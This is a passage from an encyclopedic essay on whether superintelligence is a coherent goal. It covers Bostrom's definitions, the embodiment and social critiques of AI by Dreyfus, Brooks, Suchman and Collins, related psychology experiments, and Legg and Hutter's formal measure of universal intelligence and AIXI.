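# Is superintelligence a coherent goal? The dispute over intelligence without a body or a society

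## What "superintelligence" means and what "incoherent" could mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of intelligence far above that of the most capable people. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed it for decades, mostly in forecasts and warnings about artificial intelligence (AI), and several AI companies now say they intend to build it. Many critics object that it would be dangerous, while others argue that the goal does not make sense. They say that human intelligence belongs to creatures with bodies who grow up among other people, and that the idea of superintelligence depends on leaving out both the body and the society and treating what remains as a quantity that can rise without limit. Defenders answer that the goal concerns what a system can do, and that engineers can supply a body or a society if one turns out to be necessary.

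### A definition by performance

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* applies the word to any intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Erler and Müller 2025, *AI as IA*). His earlier *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) uses a stricter standard, the best human brains, and includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields that count. Together, the two definitions describe an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all fields that matter to people.

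Both versions concern performance, and Bostrom leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a mass of cultured brain tissue. In the 2014 passage, he grants that consciousness might matter for some moral questions, but sets it aside because the book is about the causes and consequences of superintelligence. *Computing Machinery and Knowledge* (2020) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell making the same point: "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters".

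Whether a superintelligence must be one mind is less clear. In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, arguing that they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain does (nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community"). His 2014 book, however, allows a superintelligence to consist of many minds. One of the three forms it describes is collective superintelligence, a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any existing system across many very general domains.

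The definition requires outperforming people across a broad range of domains, so it excludes most machines that beat people at something. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates this with a diagram of twenty domains, in which an imaginary superintelligence outperforms people in seventeen and a "savant" does so in two. Pocket calculators and programs that predict how proteins fold are savants. Erler and Müller follow Bostrom in calling this domain-specific superintelligence. Their examples are Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level.

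Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, so it requires the breadth of superintelligence but not the large margin over people. Its definition is disputed, and for that reason Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) decline to offer one in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They cite the wording OpenAI adopted in 2018, under which AGI would outperform people "at most economically valuable work". That standard is higher than matching people, and it covers different fields from Bostrom's 1998 list, which includes general wisdom, a quality few employers pay for directly.

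Human-like intelligence is a third concept, which concerns how closely a system resembles people in how it learns, what it feels and what it cares about. A system could exceed people without resembling them, much as an aeroplane outpaces a bird without flapping. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, disputes what that comparison proves. Birds and aeroplanes share aerodynamics, but flight also serves the wish of living creatures, including the people who build aeroplanes, to get from one place to another.

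Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, trace the highest human achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories, to a combination of language, invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness. They judge that chatbots already exceed people in speed and memory but fall short because they have no body and, apparently, no awareness. Under Bostrom's definition, either lack would count against a system only if it lowered performance.

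### Four charges

A critic who calls superintelligence an incoherent goal may mean that the idea contradicts itself, that it is too vague, that superintelligence cannot exist without a body or a society, or that it is a means and cannot serve as an end.

Superintelligence can seem contradictory if it has to be superior at everything. Two competent players of tic-tac-toe always draw, so no intellect can outplay a competent person at it. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, a reference article, deals with this by requiring that performance in each domain be either well above every human's or the best possible. Bostrom's "virtually" has a similar effect. Bruiger argues that if intelligence is the ability to pass tests, somebody could devise a test to defeat any given agent, so no fixed test could measure general intelligence. This is a serious problem for the idea of an intellect that never fails,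 but less serious for a comparison with people, since a superintelligence may fail many tests as long as people fail far more of them.

An obstacle to superintelligence can look like a contradiction in the definition when it is really a fact about the world. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) considers the possibility that for every activity in which machines dominate people, there is another in which people dominate machines. If so, no machine would ever qualify as superintelligent, but nobody could discover this by inspecting the definition. An argument about superintelligence can also fail even when its definition is sound. For example, someone might use "intelligence" to mean the whole range of human mental abilities in one step and a single adjustable quantity in the next, then draw a conclusion that needs both meanings.

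Vagueness is a separate complaint from contradiction. If a town council resolves to make the high street nicer, its goal is consistent, but nobody could say when it had been met. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's book, calls his definition "provocative but fuzzy". It proposes to look only at the abilities his argument depends on, those a machine would use to improve its own intelligence, because performance on a narrow task is easier to specify.

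In Bostrom's sentence, "greatly" and "virtually all" have no exact threshold, but neither does "tall", and people still agree about who is very tall. "Domains of interest" is harder, because someone has to decide whose interest counts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues focus on such choices. They argue that intelligence is like health, because any account of it includes a view about which abilities are desirable. They list superintelligence among the concepts on which people disagree because they want different things for society. "General" is ambiguous too, and they count eight notions of generality in machine learning, from the variety of tasks a system can do to its success on data it was not trained on. They worry that a shared word makes people believe they share a goal, but they do not conclude that contested concepts are useless, since privacy and fairness are also contested.

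The objection about bodies and societies could be right even if the idea of superintelligence is consistent and precise. A whirlpool in an empty bath is a clear idea, but there cannot be one, because a whirlpool is water moving in a certain way. Bruiger raises this kind of objection, describing intelligence as an abstraction from human experience, "supposedly freed" from the embodiment on which that experience depends. An organism is embodied in this sense because it depends on its surroundings to stay alive, so events matter to it; having hardware is not enough. On this view, a machine with nothing at stake is a tool, and its intelligence is really that of its makers. Bruiger allows that engineers might re-create the organism's condition artificially, but adds that this may prove infeasible and that the result, if they succeed, may be hard to control.

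A similar charge concerns society. Pothos and Widdows connect human achievement with communities of knowledge, in which each person relies on many other people's contributions but understands very little of them. Whether the missing element is a body or a society, the charge rules out only a superintelligence that lacks it.

Finally, a goal may be incoherent because it names a means without an end, as when a driver wants to go as fast as possible but has nowhere to go. The driver's wish is clear and speed exists, but speed is useful for getting somewhere. If intelligence is skill at reaching goals, a plan to create more of it doesn't settle which goals to pursue. Bruiger distinguishes the skill of solving a problem from that of finding problems worth solving. Many defenders of superintelligence accept something close to this in the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level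 of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They can still point out that people sensibly acquire all-purpose means, such as money or literacy, before they know what they will use them for.

A reply to one charge usually doesn't answer the others. A published test with a pass mark would remove much of the vagueness, but it wouldn't answer the objection that superintelligence is a means rather than an end. A robot body might satisfy a critic who thinks that intelligence needs one, but it wouldn't settle which domains are "of interest".

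### Causal and constitutive dependence

The claim that intelligence depends on a body or a society can mean two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* explains the difference with a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both make the scone rise, but only the baking powder is an ingredient. The scone depends causally on the oven, which is no longer needed once the scone is baked, and constitutively on its ingredients, which are part of what it is. If intelligence depends causally on a body or a society, then one is needed to produce it. If the dependence is constitutive, a body or a society is part of what intelligence is, so nothing without one could count as intelligent, however well it performed.

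Researchers who stress the role of the body and the environment disagree about whether these only influence thinking or can be part of it. Gallagher, in *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition* (2023), sorts the researchers into families. Those who call cognition "embedded" hold that the environment only causally influences thinking, for instance when people shift some of the work onto things around them. Those who call it "extended" or "enactive" often hold that the environment is, in some circumstances, part of the thinking system. In August 2026, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still allowed for both views, describing the environment's role as "causal or constitutive".

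Consider a mathematician who learned her subject from teachers and textbooks. She now works alone in a cabin, with no post or telephone, and proves a new theorem. Had nobody taught her, she would have proved nothing, which is good evidence that her ability depends causally on other people. Whether other people are also part of the ability is a further question, because two accounts fit the same history. On the first, her teachers changed her brain and their role then ended. On the second, her reasoning still consists partly in following a shared practice. She writes in a notation that others maintain, and her pages count as a proof only by standards that a community upholds. Both accounts predict that a child without teachers would prove no theorems, so choosing between them takes evidence or argument about what is happening in the cabin, not facts about her schooling. Her solitude does not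 settle the matter in favour of the first account, since defenders of the second will say that she took the practice with her.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa say it is a mistake to infer that something is part of a process just because it causally affects that process. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. In their example, a spinning bowling ball interacts with the surface of the alley and the pins fall as a result, but the spinning does not extend into the alley. Their targets include Andy Clark, who holds that a writer's thoughts often take shape in a loop of scribbling and rereading, so the paper is part of the system that does the thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. First, defenders of Clark's view don't count everything with a causal connection as a part. The scratch of the pencil is causally linked to the writing, but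 it contributes nothing to the loop. Second, a part need not do by itself what the whole does, just as a neuron is part of a brain though no single neuron thinks.

Clark and David Chalmers also argue from function. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the address of a museum in a notebook, while Inga remembers it. They argue that if the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, it is part of his mind just as her memory is part of hers. Adams and Aizawa object that thoughts have meaning of their own, while ink has only the meaning people give it. Clark answers that much of what goes on in a brain has no meaning of its own either. Whoever is right, the notebook would count as part of the mind in this kind of argument because of the job it does, which allows that something else could do the same job.

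Psychologists and philosophers have applied the distinction to society. In *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010) say that when people understand one another, their interaction can be the context for that understanding, an enabling condition of it, or a constituent of it. They argue that interaction is more than context and can sometimes replace mechanisms inside the individual. Herschbach replies in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition* that their scheme does not clearly distinguish the three roles. Both papers are about social understanding, where a constitutive claim about society is easiest to make. Extending the claim to proving theorems or designing engines would take a further argument.

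The difference affects what a critic of superintelligence can conclude. If the dependence is causal, builders have to supply a body or a society at some stage, or find a substitute, and whether they can is a practical question. If it is constitutive, no performance by a system without these things would count as intelligence. A critic who takes that position has to explain why performance is not enough, since Bostrom's definition requires nothing more. A defender may answer that the critic is no longer talking about the same thing.

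### From a clear concept to a goal

A concept can be clear and still make a poor goal, because a goal also needs a test of success and a reason to pursue it, and a definition provides neither. Suppose a gardener wants a hedge with exactly as many leaves as it had last May. The idea is exact, but nobody counted the leaves then, so there is no way to tell whether the gardener has succeeded. If the gardener instead wants a hedge with an even number of leaves, counting would settle whether it has one, but it is hard to think of a reason to want that.

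In his 1998 paper, Bostrom asked when machines might reach superintelligence, and a forecast needs only a rough description of the event. An organisation that spends money on building superintelligence also needs a test for whether it has succeeded and reasons to pursue the goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe how each requirement can fail in AI research. A test fails when it does not measure what it is supposed to, which is why researchers argue over whether benchmarks of "language understanding" measure understanding. Reasons fail when incentives or luck lead a field to adopt a goal with too little scientific, engineering or social merit. Their example is the definition of AGI by economic value, and they propose replacing the single grand goal with many specific ones.

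Not every goal has to meet so strict a standard. Doctors have pursued health for centuries without one agreed test for it. They rely on many partial tests, and hardly anyone disputes the reasons for pursuing health. Defenders of superintelligence can hope to do the same, using scores in many fields instead of a single measure and citing benefits such as new medicines as the reason to build it. But if a program that only predicts how proteins fold is enough to find those medicines, the case for building an intellect superior in nearly every field has to rest on something else.

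## 1965 to 1991: the ultraintelligent machine and the first objections from body and society

The idea of building a machine far more intelligent than any person entered the technical literature with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), more than thirty years before Bostrom's first definition. Its author, Irving John Good, was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Over the next 25 years, a philosopher, a roboticist, an anthropologist and a sociologist argued that AI research had left out something intelligence needs. They were criticising the programs of their day, which differed considerably from the machine Good had in mind.

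### Good's intelligence explosion

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any engineer could. Good argues that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. People would then never need to make another invention, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

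Good's argument depends on counting machine design among the intellectual activities. A machine that surpassed everyone at mathematics, law and poetry would not set off an intelligence explosion if it designed machines no better than an average engineer. Surpassing everyone at machine design might be enough, even for a machine that could not write poetry. Good's requirement that the machine surpass people at "all" intellectual activities is therefore far broader than his argument needs. Defining such a machine also does not show that anyone could build one.

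An explosion also requires that the gains do not shrink too fast. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is better by some amount g, and each later gain is r times the one before. If r is less than one, the total improvement approaches g/(1 − r) and never passes it. With r at one half, all the later generations together add no more than the first gain did. If r is one or more, the total grows without limit. Good's definition does not fix r. His closest remark on the subject is about money. If someone could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, it seemed "fairly probable" to him that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. He does not argue for the figure, and he treats intelligence as something that more equipment increases.

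Designing a better machine may also take more than thinking. Good expected that engineers would reach the first ultraintelligent machine by successive approximation, using "speculation, theory, and experiment". If designing its successors also requires experiments, a machine that thinks faster will still have to wait for the results.

Good's machine would have a body of sorts and a teacher. He expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network that was connected to a "sensorium and motorium" (its inputs and outputs) and learned by positive and negative reinforcement. An instructor would teach it much as one teaches a child, so it would have to handle ordinary language well. He also thought natural language might be essential to scientific imagination. In the terms of the previous section, he treated a body and a society as causes of intelligence that engineers could supply.

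Good believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. He put its value at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, though he admitted that "the sign is uncertain". He forecast that the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

### Dreyfus: relevance, skill and need

Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), made the fullest early case that intelligence needs a body. Most of the programs he examined applied rules to stored facts, and he argued that such a program could never work out which facts matter.

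He borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A program that predicts horse races might do well with the facts on the racing form, such as each horse's age, jockey and past results. But a jockey's mother may have died yesterday, and he may ride badly today. A person who comes across the obituary sees at once that it matters. The program has to pick that fact out from everything else it stores, including irrelevant news about the jockey's other relatives. If it checks whether each fact is relevant, it never finishes. If its programmer rules out most facts beforehand, it will sometimes miss the one that decides the result. Adding rules about relevance doesn't help, because the program then needs more rules for when to apply them.

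Dreyfus thinks people avoid this problem because they never face neutral facts. Someone who wants to pick the winner of a race already sees the race as a risky effort, so he notices anything that could spoil it. Dreyfus traces these concerns to bodily and social needs, which a programmer cannot simply list as goals. People often discover what they needed only when they find it. For example, a man who falls in love comes to need a particular woman, though he did not need her in particular before.

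The body also contributes skill. A learner driver follows rules slowly and awkwardly, then eventually stops following them and drives smoothly. A blind man exploring with a cane notices the things it touches, not the pressure of the handle on his palm. Dreyfus believes perception works the same way. Listeners hear the same sound as different phonemes depending on the meaning they expect, so their grasp of the whole shapes how they hear the parts. He argues that a digital computer must instead build up the whole from definite parts, even if it had wheels and a mechanical arm.

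Dreyfus treats concerns as part of understanding what is relevant in a situation. He quotes Taylor's view that having a concern "just is" being aware of a situation in a certain light. But he sees no reason in principle why engineers could not build an artificial embodied agent, if they used components sufficiently like those of a human being.

The conclusion of *What Computers Can't Do* divides intelligent activities into four areas, with a forecast for each.

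| Area | Examples | Forecast in 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Rote learning, word-by-word translation | Computers can do it |
| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, proofs by a mechanical procedure | Computers can do it |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, proofs that take intuition | Computers can do part of it |
| Non-formal | Understanding language in context, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | Computers cannot do it |

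Dreyfus thought the last area was more primitive than the formal areas, not merely the most complicated, just as natural language comes before mathematics. He also wrote that "subintelligent human beings", who had come to think of themselves as computers, were the real risk, not superintelligent machines.

AI researchers scorned the critique. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) answered an earlier version of it, complaining that Dreyfus classed as impossible "programs a beginner could write". Bernard Williams noted in The New York Review of Books in 1973 that the chess program MacHack had also beaten Dreyfus. Both points count against Dreyfus's judgement of particular programs, but Williams saw that the more important part of Dreyfus's case was general.

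Dreyfus's general case also has a gap. He wrote that the accumulation of facts was the only data-processing technique that existed. But if a machine learned from examples what tends to matter, nobody would have to write the rules of relevance that cause his regress. Good's neural network, with its teacher, is a machine of this kind. Dreyfus considered a "child computer" that might learn its way to intelligence, and said that the question went beyond the psychology and technology of the time. He doubted that anything without human needs and bodily capacities could gain access to the human world, but he had not shown that it couldn't.

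### Brooks: robots without a model of the world

Dreyfus mentions a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute whose engineers had tried to simulate the robot's surroundings. This took up 90 per cent of the simulation team's effort, and the engineers concluded that it was cheaper to build a real robot and let it get its information from the world.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built a research programme on a similar idea. He argued in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) that the design of computers had shaped researchers' models of thought, and that intelligence in biological systems is completely different. *Intelligence without Representation*, also from 1991, criticises dividing intelligence into specialised problems in the hope that the pieces will one day fit together. Brooks believed human-level intelligence was "too complex and little understood" for anyone to choose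 the right pieces. He proposed building simple but complete creatures and adding to them instead.

His robots had layers of control, each connecting sensors to motors. In one of them, the lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer worked without a central map or plan, and a higher layer could override a lower one. Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, and its arm drew back whenever the hand closed. If a person put a can into the hand, Herbert took it away as if it had found the can itself, because no part of the robot recorded where the can should have come from.

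Brooks inferred from the pace of evolution that sensing and moving are the hard part, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can do both. Life took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, and less than half a billion to get from insects to people. His claim is mainly causal, that intelligence develops from the abilities to move and perceive. He expected that reasoning programs built without those abilities would not reach human-level intelligence.

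The inference from evolution is weak, since engineers need not find things difficult in the order in which evolution produced them. Herbert showed that a robot can do useful work without a model of the world, but it collected cans, which does not show that the same approach would work for algebra. In his reply, *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), Oren Etzioni accepts for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but denies that they need robots to do it. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, and experiments there are cheaper. A program that reads, moves and deletes files senses and acts in a minimal way. If that is enough, a machine can meet Brooks's demand without anything like the muscles or needs that Dreyfus had in mind.

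### Suchman and Collins: knowledge that people share

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied how people and machines interact. Her thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), published as a book in 1987, begins with two ways of sailing. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, waves and stars as he meets them; he can point to where he is going but cannot describe his course. AI researchers had taken the European as their model of intelligent action. Suchman argued that all action, even when it starts with a plan, is more like the Trukese navigator's. A plan is necessarily vague because nobody can foresee the circumstances in which it will be carried out.

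Suchman's evidence came from people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system. The system inferred what users were doing by matching the few events it could detect, such as the opening of a cover, to a plan its designers had written. She set out each session in columns, separating what the users said and did from the small part that the machine could detect.

In one session, two users wanted four copies of a document with several pages. The instructions on the display were to load all the pages together, but they put in only the first, as older copiers had required. The machine treated that page as the whole document and made four copies. "So it made four of the first?" one user asked. The display then showed that the copies were finished, which she took as a yes. She put in the second page and waited for a copy, but the machine would not continue until she removed the originals.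 A bystander who knew the copier would have understood the problem from her question, but the machine had no access to it.

Suchman makes a constitutive claim about shared understanding, not about intelligence in general. She argues that people make sense of one another's actions by using the circumstances they share and by repairing misunderstandings as they arise. She concluded that a machine which relies on a plan and a few sensors cannot judge what its user's actions mean. The sessions are good evidence about that design, but they do not show what a machine could do if it heard the question and could use it. Duguid (2012), in *On rereading*, nevertheless counts the book as a landmark among principled challenges to "strong" AI, the view that computers can do whatever people can. Suchman was more cautious about the future, writing that it "may well turn out" that meaningful action resists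 simulation by anyone who does not understand it deeply.

In *Artificial Experts* (1990), the sociologist Harry Collins argues that machines are limited because people cannot put into symbols everything that a community knows. He had reported an example in 1974, when he studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone. Those that succeeded had contact with people who had already built one, and those people often could not say which part of their know-how had made the difference.

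Collins argues that machines still seem to know things because of the way people fit them into their society. In his account, a machine can mimic people if they can mimic it, help it out or overlook its mistakes. Suppose a woman who is 69 inches tall converts her height to centimetres on a calculator. It shows 175.26, and she writes 175 on the form because she knows that nobody gives their height to a tenth of a millimetre. The calculator did the multiplication, but she judged what counted as a sensible answer. This is a problem for definitions of intelligence based on performance, because a good result may be partly the work of the people who tidy it up.

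Collins makes a constitutive claim, that knowledge belongs to communities, and a causal claim, that individuals acquire it by living among people who have it. He predicted that machines outside society would fail wherever a task depends on what a community knows but cannot spell out. The laser study supports the causal claim for one difficult skill. It gives less support to the constitutive claim, since a physicist who has learned to build the laser can take the skill to another laboratory. The argument leaves open whether a machine could become a member of a society, or learn enough of what its members know without joining it.

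### Kittens, sentences and paralysis

Psychologists have tested some of these claims about the body, beginning with animals. In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens. Eight of the pairs lived in darkness until they were between eight and twelve weeks old, then spent three hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten in each pair walked around the drum in a harness, while bars and pulleys moved the other along the same path in a small gondola. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the first could change its view by walking.

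Held and Hein then placed each kitten on a narrow bridge over a sheet of glass, with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other. Every active kitten stepped down on the shallow side in all twelve trials, while the passive kittens chose about equally between the two. The passive kittens also did not stretch out their paws when a surface came near. After two days of moving freely in a lighted room, they behaved normally.

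The experiment supports the claim that kittens normally learn to guide their movements by sight by moving themselves. That claim may be too strong, because the passive kittens may just have paid less attention. Richard Walk and colleagues reported in 1988 that kittens that could not walk about, but had interesting moving objects to watch, also learned to avoid the deep side. Stepping off a ledge safely is also very different from the abstract thought that a superintelligence would need.

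A bolder claim is that adults use the systems that control movement to understand language. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense, and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from the body. People answered faster when the movement matched the sentence, such as moving the hand towards themselves after reading that someone had given them something. This "action-sentence compatibility effect" became standard evidence for embodied theories of meaning. Richard Morey and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in 18 laboratories, with Glenberg and Kaschak taking part and the methods and analysis fixed beforehand. No laboratory found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was close to zero. The study tested only one version of the experiment, and other evidence links language to the brain's motor areas. But it removed one of the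 best-known reasons for thinking that understanding a sentence involves preparing to act.

Paralysis is a more direct test of how much bodily action thought requires. A stroke at 43 left the journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby almost completely paralysed, but he dictated a book by blinking one eyelid. Cases like his count against the view that thinking is partly a matter of moving about and handling things. They cannot show whether people need to have moved about and handled things earlier to learn to think.

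People with severe paralysis from early life can help with that question. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, and many children with its more severe forms never walk. Alexander von Gontard and colleagues (2002) gave intelligence tests to 96 children and adolescents with the disease and compared them with 45 unaffected siblings and 59 other healthy children. Those with the disease scored in the normal range, no worse than the others. The study shows that ordinary intelligence can develop with far less movement than most children have. It does not show that a child could learn without acting at all, because most of those with the disease could still speak, look around and use their hands a little.

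Collins and Dreyfus disagreed about a case of this kind. The neurologist Oliver Sacks had described Madeleine, a sixty-year-old woman who was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands. Other people had read to her all her life, and she was articulate and widely read. In *Embedded or embodied*, Collins (1996) accepted many of Dreyfus's arguments and predictions about computers but used her case against his emphasis on the individual body. Madeleine had learned about the world mainly through conversation, so Collins concluded that membership of a society matters much more than a full set of bodily skills. Dreyfus replied that she still had a body, with a front and a back, which other people could move through the world, and that she had feelings.

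In his reply, he gives up much of the argument from skill, since Madeleine could hardly have explored objects by handling them, but he keeps the argument from need. Sacks's account offers that argument some support, because Madeleine first reached out with her hand when she grew hungry after nurses left her food slightly out of reach. No human case can show whether thought is possible without needs, because every person who thinks has a body to keep alive.

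## 1998 to 2015: intelligence defined as success at goals in any environment

Dreyfus, Collins and their opponents argued about what machines lacked, but none of them had a definition of intelligence exact enough to determine which of two machines was more intelligent. From the late 1990s a few computer scientists tried to write one. They wanted it to cover people, dogs and programs, so it could not mention brains, bodies or language. Such a definition would largely answer the charges of vagueness and contradiction, since a superintelligence would be an agent with a very high score.

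One forerunner was the C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues described in 1998. Its questions look like those in an ordinary intelligence test, such as giving the letter that follows a, d, g, j (m). Its new feature was a mathematical measure of complexity that set each question's difficulty. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) admired the C-Test but considered it too passive, because the person taking it never has to act on anything.

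### Goals, rewards and environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, began with psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. Most of these describe an individual who has goals, interacts with an environment, and must cope with unforeseeable situations. Legg and Hutter condensed them into a definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition omits reasoning, planning and learning because they treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities. Any other capacity with the same effect would also count, including one that people lack.

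To turn this into mathematics, they let an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, but what earns reward differs from one environment to the next. Training a dog with treats works the same way, since the dog always wants the treat and the owner decides whether it has to sit or fetch. Whoever writes the environment therefore chooses the goal, and later critics complained that the definition leaves out whether the goal is any good.

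In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess. The player could be a person pressing buttons or a gigantic table of stored answers. Legg and Hutter say that consciousness, emotion and understanding matter only if they affect performance. Bostrom and Russell say the same about consciousness.

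### The formula

Legg and Hutter call their measure universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The letter π stands for the agent, defined as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. The letter μ stands for an environment, which is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment over its whole life. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.

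K(μ) is the complexity of the environment μ, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A string of a trillion random digits almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of complexity, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits long has a weight of 1/1,024. Σ adds up the weighted scores over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and the total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

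Some weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. Test setters mark 10 as correct, which suggests that they regard a preference for simple patterns as part of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. One can accept the razor as advice about what to believe and still doubt that it should decide which environments matter most.

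The formula puts some simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores badly because it misses even obvious patterns. Deep Blue also scores badly because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward after which observations would score higher than Deep Blue.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

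The agent that maximises Υ is called AIXI, and Hutter had defined it in 2000. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, weighted by 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation it shifts weight away from the hypotheses that predicted badly. It then works through every possible future, calculates how much reward each action would bring on average across the remaining hypotheses, and takes the action with the highest average. In the coin game, AIXI would begin with substantial weight on fair coins and simple biases, and a long run of heads would give coins biased towards heads more weight than fair ones.

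Legg and Hutter describe AIXI as a "super intelligent agent", and no agent can score higher than it on their scale. No score can exceed 1, because the weights add up to no more than 1 and so does the reward in any environment. This well-known formal version of superintelligence therefore has a built-in limit, although critics say the idea of superintelligence treats intelligence as a quantity that can rise without limit. Nobody has worked out a human score, so it is unknown how far below that limit people are.

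### Three agents and two environments

The complexity of an environment depends on the language used to describe it or, formally, on the reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the descriptions. A program for one machine will run on another if a translator program comes with it. Switching machines therefore adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, but even a few bits can change which agent counts as more intelligent.

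Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. On one reference machine, the maze has a complexity of 2 bits and the card game 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 at cards, for a total of 0.9/4 + 0.2/32, or 0.231. Agent B scores 0.6 in the maze and 1.0 at cards, for a total of 0.181. Another reference machine could swap the two complexities, and then B would lead by 0.269 to 0.078.

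| Agent | Maze | Card game | Total if the maze is simpler | Total if the card game is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.078 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.181 | 0.269 |
| C | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.269 | 0.280 |

A change smaller than a complete swap can reverse the order. A leads only if the maze has more than 8/3 times the weight of the card game, so the maze's program must be at least two bits shorter than the card game's. If it is only one bit shorter, B leads.

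Agent C beats A in both environments, and it beats B in the maze and equals it at cards. C therefore dominates both agents, meaning that it does at least as well as each of them in every environment and better in at least one. People who disagree about how much mazes matter can still agree that C is the best of the three, as long as they give both environments positive weight.

Bostrom's definition can use this idea. If a machine outperformed people in every field on an agreed list, it would rank above them even without an overall score. His "virtually all" weakens the result a little, because a machine that loses in even one field no longer dominates, and someone who cares enough about that field can still rank people higher. Dominance also shows which agent is ahead but not by how much, so "greatly exceeds" would need a separate margin in each field.

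The list of environments has to be restricted. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents, B and C, ever behave differently, there is a first situation in which they choose different actions. Some environment leads both agents to that situation, then gives full reward forever if the agent makes B's choice and no reward forever if it makes any other. B beats C there, however foolish B is elsewhere. By the same construction, AIXI does not dominate even an agent that does nothing. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" keeps such contrived environments off the list, but someone then has to decide what belongs on it, a difficulty that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise.

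### Bad priors

Leike and Hutter's paper did more damage to the idea of a single score. AIXI's prior, the weights it gives to environments before it has seen anything, depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that gives a large weight to an environment with a trap. This environment seems normal as long as the agent follows a particular policy, but once the agent departs from that policy, it receives no further reward.

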